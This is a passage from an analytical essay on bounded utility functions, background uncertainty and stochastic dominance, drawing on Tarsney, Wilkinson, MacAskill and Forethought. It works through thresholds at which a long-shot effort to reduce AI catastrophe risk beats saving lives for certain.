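Her answer also depends on future people being better off than the background average. With a background population of 10^20 and an average welfare of 3, she would give up as much as 100 million LE of present welfare to *raise* the probability of the catastrophe by one in a billion. Tarsney and Thomas expect the average to be near zero, and perhaps slightly below it, if the background consists mainly of small, short-lived animals. If it consists mainly of advanced alien civilisations, they think the average could be very high, very low or anything in between.

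### Goods with separate limits

A theory can also depart from a single total by giving different goods their own limits. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, compares two ways of bounding the difference that humanity makes. An agent can subtract the bads from the goods and apply a bounded function to the result, or apply the function to goods and bads separately and combine the results. Its example is a choice between ten units of good with one of bad, and five units of good with none. With the symmetric hyperbolic function and a scale of 1, the joint method assigns these options values of 0.9 and 0.83, so it favours the first. The separate method assigns them 0.41 and 0.83, so it favours the second.

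Forethought finds the separate method more natural. On the joint method, if a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out an even larger amount of happiness, adding a good society around a single star could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one. But on the separate method, a tiny amount of suffering can remove much of a future's value. Suppose goods and bads have equal limits and a good society around one star reaches half the upper limit. A civilisation spanning 10^22 stars then loses more than half of the achievable value if it puts one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad use.

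If the separate limits apply to the whole universe instead, the background matters again. Let utility be G/(G + k) − S/(S + k), where G is all the happiness in the universe, S is all the suffering, and k is 10^10 LE. With a large background of both, utility is nearly linear in small changes to either, but an extra LE of suffering counts ((G + k)/(S + k))² times as much as an extra LE of happiness. If the background contains 10^15 LE of happiness and 10^12 of suffering, this ratio is about 980,000. A future that adds a trillion LE of happiness and two million of suffering is then bad on balance. If the background suffering is 10^16 LE instead, the ratio is 0.01, and the agent would add 99 LE of suffering to gain one of happiness.

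Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by William MacAskill that grew out of joint work with Tarsney, takes this idea much further. It counts happiness and suffering separately and gives each region in a space of possible types of experience its own bounded function, so a varied world is better than one full of copies of the best life. Equal benefits can then add different amounts of value, and MacAskill accepts that one outcome may be worse than another even though it is better for some people and worse for nobody.

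On such a view, the background makes the function nearly linear only for types of experience that it already contains. Suppose for simplicity that each type has a hyperbolic function with a scale of 10^10 LE, and that the background contains 10^15 LE of one type and none of another. The first LE of the new type then counts for about as much as another 10^10 LE of the common one. But in a choice between ten LE of the new type for certain and a chance of 10^12 LE of it, the function is as curved as it would be in an empty universe, so the prize counts for only about 1 per cent of its linear value. If the prize were spread equally over 10,000 new types, it would count for 99 per cent, even though the background contains none of them.

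MacAskill's preferred version assumes that each experience affects only a tiny region of the space and that the functions stay nearly linear until very many similar experiences exist. Value then simply adds up for most small or varied populations, and alien lives unlike ours do not affect how we should rank our own futures.

He regards very bad worlds as the strongest objection to his view. On that view, once a world contains enough suffering of some type, more of it counts for almost nothing, so adding any amount of it along with one barely good life can be better than doing nothing. An agent whose utility is a bounded function of a single total never accepts this trade when she is certain of the outcome. But MacAskill points out that if her function has a lower limit, she accepts something similar under uncertainty. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain an enormous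 amount of suffering. If that amount is large enough, she will choose an act that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it is not.

In an infinite universe, other civilisations may already have filled every region of the space. In the simplest version of the view, nothing anyone adds would then make any difference, as with a hard cap. MacAskill leans towards letting additions to a full region count for an infinitesimal amount, so an agent could still prefer more happiness to less.

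## What counts as background, and how large and uncertain it is

Whether an agent's background is large, uncertain and independent enough to make her bounded utility function nearly linear in effect depends first on what the function covers. She could put a limit on the value of the whole universe, on the value of life that originates on Earth, or on the difference she makes.

### Limiting the difference one makes

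An agent's difference is how much better the outcome is than it would have been if she had done nothing. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) distinguish aversion to risk about that difference from aversion to risk about how good the world turns out. In one example, Evie has $1,000 to give away. She thinks preventing human extinction is extraordinarily valuable, but that her money has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing it. She could instead fund a health programme that will very probably do a modest amount of good. Many donors in her position choose the health programme and say they are risk-averse. Risk aversion explains their choice only if it is about the difference they make. Extinction threatens the world whichever way Evie gives, and aversion to bad outcomes for the world might even strengthen her reasons to work against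 it.

If an agent's utility is a bounded function of only the difference she makes, background value doesn't enter it, so with a scale of 10^10 LE she still chooses to save the 100 lives for certain.

The price is that she will sometimes choose a stochastically dominated option. Greaves and colleagues show this with a coin toss.

| Option | Total value, heads | Total value, tails | Her difference, heads | Her difference, tails |
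|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |

A and B each have an even chance of producing a total of 10. Otherwise A produces 20 and B produces 20 + x, so B dominates whenever x is positive. But A guarantees a difference of 10, while B has an even chance of making no difference, so an agent who is risk-averse about the difference she makes, d, prefers A when x is small. If her utility is the square root of d, she prefers A for any x below 20. (The working paper gives 2.5, but its own numbers yield 20.) Bounding her utility makes the problem worse. If her utility is d/(d + 10), A is worth 0.5 and B is worth less than 0.5, so she prefers A however large x is.

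Groups of such agents can also achieve less together than they could have. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each either save two lives for certain while causing a harm equal to x lives, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds, so if both men gamble, they save four lives and do no harm. If each values making a difference of d lives at d/(d + 2), each prefers the safe option whenever x is below 1. If x is 0.9, their safe choices together do the equivalent of saving 2.2 lives, when gambling would have saved four for certain.

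Greaves and colleagues conclude that preferences like these cannot come purely from benevolence, which they understand as preferring whatever makes the world better. They don't claim that the preferences are wrong, and they consider whether a wish for a meaningful life might justify them. A donor can therefore avoid the argument from the background by applying the bound to the difference she makes, but she can't call this caution about how well the world will go. The same applies if she ignores tiny probabilities, because the chance that her $1,000 prevents extinction is tiny, while the chance of extinction may not be.

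### Limiting the value of life from Earth

An agent who instead cares only about life that originates on Earth still has a background, which includes every creature that has already lived there. Tarsney argues that even someone who cares only about her village, or only about herself, is usually far less sure how well things will go overall than how much one ordinary decision will add.

Everything that has happened on Earth so far is minute compared with a prize of 10^52 lives. If the background were known to be the size of Earth's history so far, even a hyperbolic utility function would be sharply curved over the prize. But wide enough uncertainty about the background can still make the long shot dominant.

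This scope is also a problem for anyone who thinks that life elsewhere matters. Adding the uncertain value of the rest of the universe can make one option dominant when it was not dominant on Earth's value alone. An agent who applies her limit only to Earth's share may then choose an option that is worse for the universe by the standard that Greaves and colleagues use.

### How widely the background is spread

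Tarsney concludes that the interquartile range of our uncertainty about the universe's total value must be at least on the order of 10^9 LE, and may be far larger. He gives three sources of this uncertainty.

One part of the background is life on Earth up to now. Estimates of present animal populations imply that more than 10^18 mammals and more than 10^21 vertebrates have lived, and even the present numbers are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Nobody knows whether these animals' lives have been good or bad on average. The table shows how wide an agent's interquartile range for each group's average welfare would have to be to produce a given spread in total value on its own.

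| Group | Approximate number so far | Doubt about average welfare that gives 10^9 LE | Doubt that gives 10^11 LE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10^11 | 0.01 LE | 1 LE |
| Mammals | 10^18 | 10^-9 LE | 10^-7 LE |
| Vertebrates | 10^21 | 10^-12 LE | 10^-10 LE |

The right-hand column matters for the choice between 100 lives and the long shot. Tarsney's threshold for dominance is the value of the sure thing divided by the interquartile range of the background. With a spread of 10^9 LE, the threshold is about 10^-7, a hundred times higher than the long shot's probability of 10^-9. For the long shot to dominate, the spread has to be well above 10^11 LE. Tarsney calls a spread that large quite plausible but perhaps not indisputable. Doubt about human history probably isn't enough, since the agent would have to be unsure about the value of the average past life by much more than the whole value of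 a typical happy life. If she counts animals, almost any doubt about their welfare is enough.

But her doubt might not widen the whole distribution. If she is 80 per cent confident that animals have no welfare, the middle half of her distribution reflects little besides human history. Her remaining 20 per cent credence widens the tails but leaves a narrow peak in the centre.

Life elsewhere is another source of uncertainty. Nobody knows how large the universe is, how many planets in it have life, how many creatures live on each, or how well their lives go. If an agent thinks that Earth is probably the only inhabited planet, this uncertainty adds little spread to the middle of her distribution, though it still adds spread to the tails.

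Tarsney's remaining source of background uncertainty is the outcome of other people's choices. If n future choices resemble the present one and have independent results, the spread of their combined effect grows in proportion to √n. Ten billion choices, each with a spread of 10 LE, give a combined spread of about a million LE. That is much larger than the stakes of most everyday decisions, but far below 10^9 LE. This source also can't produce heavy tails if each choice has a limited range of outcomes.

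Even a background of 10^9 LE is large compared with what is at stake in most moral disagreements about a single act. Tarsney considers agents who give weight to promises, friendship or their own projects as well as to total value. Unless an agent weights these considerations at something like a billion lives, they barely widen the range of payoffs relative to the background, so dominance still constrains her choices.

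### Whether the tails are heavy enough

Tarsney offers three arguments that our uncertainty has tails at least as heavy as exponential. The simplest is that if the tails were thinner, the ratio between the probabilities of two totals 1 LE apart would grow without limit further into the tail. An agent would then be vastly more confident that the universe contains some enormous quantity of net suffering than that it contains that quantity plus one LE, and none of her evidence could support such confidence.

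For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10^15 LE, the absurdity appears only very far out. The ratio between the probabilities of neighbouring intervals 1 LE wide doesn't reach 2 until about 7 × 10^29 LE from the mean. An agent who says she has no considered opinions about such totals, and that a normal distribution is merely a convenient summary of the opinions she does have, can't use its extreme tail to justify refusing a favourable gamble. Tarsney's argument therefore still has force against her.

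His more concrete argument starts from cosmology. If the universe is finite and has the simplest shape, its size depends on how curved space is. The curvature parameter Ω lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller Ω means a flatter and larger universe. A prior probability distribution that the cosmologist Mihran Vardanyan and colleagues proposed in 2009, called the astronomer's prior, spreads probability evenly over that range. The radius of curvature a is proportional to Ω^(-1/2), so Ω is proportional to a^(-2). An even spread over Ω therefore gives the radius a density of

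p(a) ∝ |dΩ/da| ∝ a^(-3)

Volume V is proportional to a³, so a is proportional to V^(1/3), and the density of the volume is

p(V) = p(a) · da/dV ∝ V^(-1) · V^(-2/3) = V^(-5/3)

Under this distribution, the chance that the universe exceeds a given volume falls only 100-fold when the volume grows 1,000-fold, whereas an exponential tail eventually falls much faster.

The exponent comes entirely from the prior. Measurements can't fix Ω more precisely than about 10^-4, so they rule out small universes but don't change the relative probabilities that the prior gives to very large ones. A prior that is uniform in the logarithm of Ω gives a still heavier tail, but its total probability is infinite if it extends to zero. If the prior density is proportional to Ω^m near zero, the density of the volume is proportional to V^(-1−2(m+1)/3), which is heavier than exponential for every m above −1. To get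 a tail thinner than exponential, the prior would have to vanish near Ω = 0 faster than exp(−c/Ω^(3/2)) for every constant c, which is an extreme prior for a universe that looks nearly flat. So the exact shape of the tail depends on the choice of prior, but the tail is heavy under most reasonable priors.

The prior also implies a spread in volume. If V₁ is the smallest volume that the data allow, the quartiles are about 1.5 V₁ and 8 V₁, an interquartile range of about 6.5 V₁. Tarsney cites a lower bound of 7.7 times the volume of the observable universe, which would make the range about 50 observable universes, or at least five trillion galaxies. That range reaches 10^11 LE if every five trillion galaxies contain about as much value, good or bad, as one human history.

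Volume cannot be negative, however, and a long shot can dominate a sure thing only if the lower tail of total value is heavy. That tail comes from the possibility that the average life elsewhere is bad. Tarsney assumes only that average welfare has some chance of being positive and some chance of being negative, and that life is not much sparser in larger universes. He regards the assumption about welfare as unassailable. If an agent were certain that the average was positive, her background value would have a lower bound, and no long shot could dominate a sure thing for her.

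Tarsney's last argument is that an agent who is unsure which distribution to use should average the candidates, and that the heaviest-tailed candidate always dominates the average far enough out. Even a tiny credence in that candidate can matter. Suppose she gives a Laplace distribution a credence of one in a trillion and gives the rest to a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Both have the same centre, and the Laplace distribution's scale is also σ. The normal distribution alone has an infinite decay rate, but the mixture has a decay rate of about 8/σ, so it gives the same guarantee as a pure Laplace distribution about an eighth as wide.

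Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, raises a doubt that applies to arguments of this type. Even if it is overconfident to give any possible outcome a probability of zero, it doesn't follow that every possible probability distribution over outcomes deserves some credence, and an agent might reasonably reject some distributions altogether. But Tarsney's argument requires some credence in only one heavy-tailed distribution, and the one from the cosmological model is hard to dismiss completely.

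### Whether the background is independent of the choice

The dominance results also assume that the background is independent of whether the long shot succeeds. Suppose an agent can save s lives for certain, or try for a prize so large that it would lift any plausible background above any total in question. The long shot is at least as likely to reach a total of t if

P(success and B < t) ≥ P(t − s ≤ B < t)

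With a Laplace background of scale λ, dividing both sides by P(B < t) gives, for every t below the centre,

P(success | B < t) ≥ s/λ, approximately

If success is independent of the background, the left-hand side is p. Otherwise, the relevant probability is that of success in worlds where the background is poor.

In the case of AI, the background and the chance of success could be linked, because the difficulty of making advanced AI safe may be much the same everywhere. If it is very hard, other civilisations will tend to have failed, and work on the problem here may be nearly hopeless too. If s is 100 and λ is 10^12 LE, the threshold is 10^-10. Suppose that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, that the chance of success is 2 × 10^-9 if it is easy and 10^-12 if it is hard, and that the background is centred 5λ lower in the hard case. The overall chance of success is then about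 10^-9, ten times the threshold. But far into the lower tail of the background, hard worlds are about 150 times as likely as easy ones, so the chance of success there is about 1.4 × 10^-11, which is below the threshold. The long shot therefore no longer dominates, and an agent whose utility rises mainly at low totals can reasonably refuse it.

If safety work makes more difference where the problem is hard, the effect reverses and the long shot dominates more easily. It isn't obvious which assumption is closer to the truth. Extra work is least likely to matter where the problem is hopeless or would be solved anyway, and the agent would need to know how other civilisations fare in the intermediate cases.

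The value of our own future can't be independent of the choice, because the long shot pays off only in worlds where that future would otherwise have been lost. This dependence favours the long shot if the future is sure to be good. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and the size of the future is uncertain by much more than λ. In the other 90 per cent of worlds, the total is already so high that 100 extra lives don't affect whether it reaches a low level. The sure thing affects the chance of reaching a low level only in the catastrophe worlds, so the threshold falls from 10^-10 to 10^-11.

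The possibility of a bad future has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a surviving civilisation would contain vast net suffering, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving it includes a one-in-ten-billion chance of a total far below almost any that the background would produce by itself. The sure thing carries no such risk, so the long shot can't dominate unless the spread of the background is comparable to the amount of suffering at stake, which is a far stronger requirement than 10^11 LE.

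Some uncertainties, such as which beings are conscious or how much value a digital mind can have, affect the value of alien civilisations and of our own future together. An agent can handle these by supposing each answer true in turn. If the long shot dominates on every answer, it dominates overall, because the overall probability of reaching any total is a weighted average of the probabilities on each answer. But only the background uncertainty that remains once she has fixed the answer counts, so doubt about consciousness in general can't serve as the independent background.

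Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats her own choice as evidence about the world. If people much like her exist on other planets, her decision to take the long shot is evidence that they take theirs. The background then varies with her choice, so none of the theorems apply directly.

### Infinite worlds

The universe may also be infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, note that the inflationary theory of the early universe, which is influential but disputed, implies this. Some versions of the standard cosmological model also imply that random fluctuations will keep producing life forever. The total value of such a universe is infinite or undefined whatever anyone does. If the total is infinite and positive, an agent whose utility is a bounded function of it is always at her upper limit. A risk-neutral agent can't improve the total either,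 since adding a finite amount to infinity changes nothing.

Tarsney and Wilkinson let a risk-neutral agent compare infinite worlds by adding up the differences between them. Suppose one world has values of 0, 1 and 1 at its first three locations, where a location might be a person or a point in space and time. Another has values of 1, 0 and 0 there, and both have a value of 1 at each of infinitely many other locations. Subtracting the second world from the first at each location gives −1, 1, 1 and then zeros, which add up to 1, so the first world is better. A second principle extends this method to gambles. It multiplies each possible value at each location by the change in its probability, then adds up the results. Almost every existing proposal for ranking infinite worlds implies the first principle, and together the two principles allow an agent to ignore everything she can't affect.

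If an agent with bounded utility ignores everything her choices can't change, she also removes the background and leaves only the finite part she can change. If she applies a bounded function to that part, her utility is curved again, as in the original example. If she instead adds up the differences in expected value, she is risk-neutral because she has accepted an additive principle, not because of any background.

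She could instead calculate her expected utility within ever larger finite regions, and choose the option that does best in every region beyond a certain size. If the total value of the regions grows without limit, the results about known backgrounds still apply, so a hyperbolic utility function makes her nearly risk-neutral and an exponential one leaves her as cautious as before. But her choices may depend on the shape of the regions, which seems arbitrary.

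Tarsney assumes that the correct theory of value can compare infinite worlds, so someone could be certain the universe is infinite but unsure how good it is. He adds that infinite worlds threaten expected value theory at least as much as they threaten dominance. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers expected value theory, but it doesn't provide the finite, additive background that his theorems use.

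### Futures with no expected value

Tarsney and Wilkinson suspect that options whose effects are finite but have no upper limit are a greater difficulty than infinite value itself. Wilkinson develops the point with a model in which life survives to a date so remote that our evidence supports no specific predictions beyond it. By then, the expansion of the universe may have separated life into clusters that can no longer reach one another. Each cluster may die out or found another, independently of the rest, and Wilkinson assumes that founding is at least as likely as dying out. Total value is proportional to the clusters' combined lifespan in years, and in the simplest version an average year is equally likely to be good or bad.

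Suppose the two rates are equal. A civilisation that starts with one cluster then has one cluster on average at every later time. Over unlimited time, its expected number of cluster-years is infinite, even though it is certain to die out eventually, so its actual total will be finite. The good half of the possibilities therefore contributes plus infinity to expected value and the bad half minus infinity, so the sum is undefined.

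Any positive credence in this model makes the expected value of every option undefined. An agent who maximises expected value then can't even say that two breakfast cereals are equally good when neither foreseeably affects the future. Wilkinson answers several doubts about the model. We don't know that endless growth is impossible. The laws of physics may rule out a single disaster that destroys every cluster at once. Even if good futures are likelier than bad ones, that only tilts the distribution without making its expected value finite.

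Tarsney's cosmological argument also makes the expected value of the background undefined if average welfare could have either sign, because a volume with a density proportional to V^(-5/3) has an infinite mean. This causes no problem as long as the background is independent of the agent's choice, because she can compare options by the expected difference in their value. She can't always do this in Wilkinson's model, because the value of the future whose probability she is trying to change is heavy-tailed.

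Dominance still ranks saving a life today above doing nothing, if the distant future has the same distribution either way, because saving the life raises every possible total by the same amount. It also favours making good futures more likely and bad ones less likely. But reducing the risk of extinction makes very good and very bad totals both more likely, so it doesn't dominate doing nothing.

A utility function with upper and lower limits always gives an answer, because the average of a bounded quantity is always finite. Wilkinson regards this as a surprising argument for departing from risk neutrality, but he doesn't endorse it, because there is a risk-neutral alternative. He proposes leaving out equal slices of probability at the best and worst ends of the distribution, averaging the rest, and taking the value the average approaches as the slices shrink to nothing. For a distribution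 symmetrical about zero, that value is zero. The theory violates the axiom of independence, which says that mixing two options with the same third option should not change their ranking.

Wilkinson's theory also makes the risk-neutral agent a more extreme standard to compare a bounded agent with. If the distant future leans towards good, a risk-neutral agent must value any increase in the probability of reaching it, however slight, above any finite number of present lives, whereas a bounded agent need not.

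## Whether AI risk reduction comes out as a risk-neutral agent would rank it

A bounded agent's utility curve assigns utility to outcomes, and the outcome at stake in an AI catastrophe is the whole of humanity's future. One person's work on AI safety can lower the probability of a catastrophe only very slightly, but this small change in probability does not keep her on a short, nearly straight stretch of the curve. It therefore does not show that she should value the work as a risk-neutral agent does.

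### Small probabilities and large outcomes

Let s be the value of the sure thing, a the value of the long shot's prize, p the probability of winning it, and b a known background. The long shot raises expected utility by

p[u(b + a) − u(b)]

Expected utility is exactly linear in probability, whatever the shape of u, because p only multiplies the difference in utility. Halving p therefore halves the expected gain. How much u bends depends on the distance from b to b + a, which is 10^52 LE whether p is 0.5 or 10^-30.

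An agent with the hyperbolic utility function x/(x + k), where k is 10^10 LE, and a background of 10^12 LE counts a prize of 10^52 LE as only about 10^12 LE, a discount by a factor of 10^40. Making p smaller doesn't change this discount. It disappears only if the background is large compared with the prize.

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on what people who care about the long-term future should work on, Forethought repeats its argument that any difference we can make is small next to the value of alien civilisations, and adds that a bounded agent would still care much more about losses than gains. The argument works if "difference" means the gap between a world with our future and one without it, and the background is much larger than that gap, but not if "difference" means the small change in probability that one donor can make.

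Suppose two AI safety projects cost the same and aim to prevent the same catastrophe, but one lowers its probability by 2 × 10^-9 and the other by 10^-9. Because expected utility is linear in probability, every agent who prefers survival counts the first project as exactly twice as good, whether or not her utility is bounded. This result doesn't require a large or uncertain background. A bound can change her ranking only when she compares AI risk reduction with another kind of benefit, such as saving people now, or compares futures of different sizes.

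### How probable the long shot has to be

An agent with a known background prefers the long shot if

p[u(b + a) − u(b)] > u(b + s) − u(b)

For the hyperbolic function, a gain of d on top of b adds kd/((b + k)(b + k + d)) to utility. Putting a and s in place of d and dividing gives

p > s(b + k + a) / (a(b + k + s))

When s is small next to b + k, the right-hand side is close to s/a + s/(b + k). The first term is the risk-neutral agent's threshold, and the second is the extra probability the hyperbolic agent demands because her utility curve bends. If the prize a is small next to b + k, the second term is much smaller than the first, and she chooses almost as a risk-neutral agent would. If the prize is far larger than b + k, her threshold is about s/(b + k), and a bigger prize barely lowers it.

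For the exponential function, 1 − exp(−x/k), the factor exp(−b/k) cancels and leaves

p > (1 − exp(−s/k)) / (1 − exp(−a/k))

This is approximately s/k when k is much larger than s and much smaller than a. The background cancels, as it does in all the exponential agent's comparisons.

Both thresholds equal s/H, where H is the agent's headroom, the limit described earlier on how much any prize can count for. H is b + k for the hyperbolic agent, k for the exponential agent and about k²/(2b) for the Gaussian agent. With k at 10^10 LE and a background b of 10^15 LE, the Gaussian agent's headroom is about 50,000 LE, so it won't give up saving 100 lives for certain in exchange for a chance at any future, however good, unless that chance is above about 1 in 500.

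The agent prefers the long shot only if it values the prize at more than s/p. In the running case, s is 100 lives and p is 10^-9, so the break-even value is 10^11 LE.

### The threshold at which every agent must agree

Uncertainty about the background produces a threshold of the same form. *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance*, a forum post that explains Tarsney's argument, gives an example that helps show why. One option makes one person happier for certain, and a risky option has a 10 per cent chance of making 20 people happier. The post then subtracts a random whole number from 1 to 19 from either result. The risky option now has a 10 per cent chance of a positive total, while the safe option has none. The safe option has a 1 in 19 chance of reaching at least zero, which is still lower than the risky option's 10 per cent.

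The safe option's one person affects whether a given total is reached only if the random number leaves the result exactly one short, which has a probability of 1 in 19. The risky option makes a difference whenever it succeeds and the result would otherwise have fallen short by any amount. It stays ahead down to a total of −9, where the two options tie, and below that the safe option is ahead. The risky option would need a background with a long lower tail to stay ahead at every total.

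When the background is continuous and the prize is so large that its exact size doesn't matter, the long shot dominates if p is above s times the maximum of f(x)/F(x) over all x. Here f is the background's density and F(x) is the probability that the background falls below x. For a Laplace background of scale λ, this threshold is s/λ, as given earlier. The interquartile range (IQR) is about 1.39λ, so the threshold is about 1.39 × s/IQR. For a Cauchy background, it is about 1.45 × s/IQR.

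Tarsney reaches a similar figure without choosing a particular distribution. Half of the probability lies within the interquartile range, so the average density there is 0.5/IQR, and the likeliest interval of length s must have a probability of at least 0.5 × s/IQR. By his Necessity Theorem, a long shot whose probability is below about that level can't dominate, however large its prize. The peak density is 1.39 times the interquartile average for a Laplace distribution and 1.27 times for a Cauchy, so the exact shape makes little difference. He uses s/IQR as a working rule, accurate to within a factor of about two. If the sure thing saves 10 lives and the interquartile range is 10^9 LE, the threshold is about 10^-8.

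A prize of 10^52 LE is so much larger than any moderate spread in the background that treating it as infinite hardly changes the threshold. The interquartile range therefore takes the place of the hyperbolic agent's b + k, because a prize can't help by more than the background's likely shortfall.

The threshold s/H is still specific to an agent with a particular utility function, who is indifferent there and should take the long shot above it and refuse it below. Above the dominance threshold, every agent with an increasing utility function must take the long shot. Below it, whether an agent may take it depends on her utility function.

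### The running case at different backgrounds

The next table applies the hyperbolic threshold, with k at 10^10 LE, to the choice between saving 100 lives for certain and a chance of saving 10^52. The last column repeats the choice with the chance reduced to 10^-30.

| Known background (LE) | What the prize counts for (LE) | Lowest acceptable p | Choice at p = 10^-9 | Choice at p = 10^-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
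| 0 | 10^10 | 10^-8 | sure thing | sure thing |
| 10^12 | 10^12 | 10^-10 | long shot | sure thing |
| 10^20 | 10^20 | 10^-18 | long shot | sure thing |
| 10^35 | 10^35 | 10^-33 | long shot | long shot |
| 10^54 | 9.9 × 10^51 | 10^-50 | long shot | long shot |

The curve is nearly straight over the whole prize only in the bottom row, because the background in that row is worth about a hundred futures like the one at stake. If one other civilisation had produced as much value as ours could, the hyperbolic agent would give our future half the value a risk-neutral agent would. With a hundred such civilisations, she ranks AI risk reduction against all other options, including other long shots, almost exactly as a risk-neutral agent does.

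For backgrounds between about 10^11 and 10^54 LE, her utility curve bends sharply over the prize, but a probability of 10^-9 is still high enough for her to choose the long shot over saving 100 lives. A risk-neutral agent would make the same choice but value the long shot more. With a background of 10^12 LE, she would switch to the sure thing if it saved more than about 1,000 people, whereas a risk-neutral agent would switch only if it saved 10^43.

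The bounded agent also ranks long shots against each other differently than a risk-neutral agent does. Suppose one project has a 10^-9 chance of securing a future of 10^52 lives across the galaxies, and another has a 2 × 10^-9 chance of securing a future of 10^16 lives on Earth. A risk-neutral agent values the galactic project about 5 × 10^35 times as highly. With a background of 10^12 LE, the bounded agent counts both futures as worth about 10^12 LE, so she values the earthly project almost twice as highly because it is twice as likely to succeed. Her case for reducing AI risk therefore depends on whether people survive and do well, and hardly at all on how far they spread.

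At p = 10^-30 the break-even background value rises to 10^32 LE. An agent with bounded utility saves the 100 people at any smaller background, although the long shot's expected value is still 10^22 LE. If the background is uncertain, the long shot dominates at p = 10^-30 only if the background's interquartile range is above about 1.4 × 10^32 LE, compared with about 1.4 × 10^11 LE at p = 10^-9. Tarsney finds a spread of the smaller size plausible, and thinks that at p = 10^-30 rationality more plausibly permits the sure thing.

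An agent who is permitted to decline the long shot at 10^-30 isn't required to, and one whose utility rises mainly at very high totals can still choose it. For other agents, a commenter on the forum post suggests a tie-breaker when neither option dominates. Some background would make the option with the higher expected value dominant, but no background would make the other option dominant, so an agent who is unsure which background is right has a reason to prefer the one with the higher expected value. But if she can put credences on the candidate backgrounds, she should average them, weighted by those credences, and treat the result as her background. If the long shot doesn't dominate on that background, the fact that it would dominate on another gives her little reason to choose it.

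### Putting in numbers for AI

The running case treats the long shot as yielding 10^52 LE or nothing. That is accurate only if catastrophe is otherwise certain. Suppose instead that the probability of catastrophe is q, and that the long shot lowers it to q − p. With probability 1 − q humanity survives anyway, and the 100 lives then come on top of 10^52 others. The hyperbolic agent is so close to her limit in that case that they add almost nothing to her utility. They matter to her only if the catastrophe happens, so her threshold becomes

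p > q × s/(b + k), approximately

If q is 0.1, the long shot wins once b + k is above 10^10 LE, not 10^11.

This correction has a useful consequence. Work on AI safety might plausibly remove some fraction f of the risk, whatever the risk is, so that p = fq. The q on each side then cancels and leaves

f > s/(b + k)

Someone who puts the chance q of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10 and someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000 can therefore agree about whether to fund the same grant, provided they agree about the fraction f of that chance it would remove. The exponential agent's condition is f > s/k. The condition for dominance is roughly f > 1.4 × s/IQR, if the size of the future is much more uncertain than the background. A nearly linear agent also has to consider q, because she compares fqa with s, but with a at 10^52, even a q of 1 in a million doesn't change her choice.

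The cancellation depends on her valuing 100 lives less if humanity is likely to flourish, which many people will find an odd implication of a bounded function. It also assumes that the future is good and far larger than b + k.

There is hardly any evidence about the remaining quantity, f. Nobody can observe how much a grant changed the probability of an event that hasn't happened, and there is no frequency from past cases to extrapolate from. Tarsney stipulates his probabilities and describes modelling the real ones as a large project in itself. The forum poster knew of nobody who had applied the threshold rigorously to actual projects.

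The values of f in the next table are therefore assumptions, used only to illustrate the arithmetic. The table also assumes that $5,000 is certain to save one life.

| Undertaking | Lives the same money or time could save | Assumed fraction of the risk removed | Break-even value s/f (LE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government programme costing $10 billion | 2 million | 1 in 100 | 2 × 10^8 |
| One person's career | 500 | 1 in 10 million | 5 × 10^9 |
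| Grant of $100,000 | 20 | 1 in 1 billion | 2 × 10^10 |

With an interquartile range of 10^9 LE, which is Tarsney's lower estimate of our uncertainty, the government programme dominates saving the 2 million people, but the career and the grant don't dominate their alternatives. With a range of 10^11 LE, all three dominate their alternatives. If each fraction is a thousand times smaller, the grant's break-even value rises to 2 × 10^13 LE, and the range has to be about 3 × 10^13 LE for the grant to dominate.

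The size of an undertaking doesn't by itself change its break-even value. If the government programme's benefits are proportional to its budget, a donor who contributes $1,000 removes one billionth of the risk and gives up a fifth of a life, so her break-even value is still 2 × 10^8 LE. Tarsney makes the same point about any limited resource, comparing how much a unit of it changes the probability with how much good that unit would do elsewhere. A very small p can come from an ineffective project or from a small contribution to an effective one, but only the ineffective project has a higher break-even value.

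Safety work can also backfire, for instance by helping developers build dangerous systems sooner. Because expected utility is linear in probability, only the net effect on the risk matters to the agent. If a grant is 60 per cent likely to lower the risk by some amount and 40 per cent likely to raise it by the same amount, its net effect is a fifth of that amount, and its break-even value is five times that of a grant certain to lower the risk by the full amount. If the grant is more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, no background makes it worth funding.

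### Improving the future instead of saving it

Some work on advanced AI has aims other than survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* opposes Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought argues that decisions made around the arrival of artificial general intelligence could fix who holds power, what legal rights digital beings have and who owns resources in space. Influencing those decisions could improve the future without changing the probability of catastrophe.

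The essay divides the expected value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with subscripts x for the action and b for doing nothing useful:

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The term containing P_x − P_b is the gain from making survival more likely, and the other term is the gain from making a surviving future better. In the essay's example, governments can remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, which would make the future permanently 5 per cent less valuable. The survival term is 0.01K and the other term is −0.05K, so a risk-neutral agent would reject this. An agreement that put all advanced AI under one unaccountable authority to cut the risk from AI by a percentage point could involve the same tradeoff.

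A hyperbolic agent with headroom H must choose between forming the world government, which gives 0.95K for certain, and refusing, which gives a 0.99 chance of K. She forms it if H is below about 0.24K, because losing 5 per cent of the value then reduces her expected utility less than a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. If H is above that, she refuses, as the risk-neutral agent does. The background therefore need only be about a quarter as valuable as our future for the two agents to make the same choice here, but agreement to within 1 per cent on every choice requires a background about 100 times as valuable.

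A large background therefore raises the value of survival compared with saving lives now, but it also weakens the reason a bounded agent might have had for treating survival as all that matters. Forethought makes a related objection to defending Maxipok with a bound on value. For that defense to work, the bound has to be low enough that most surviving futures come close to it, but high enough that the world isn't already near it.

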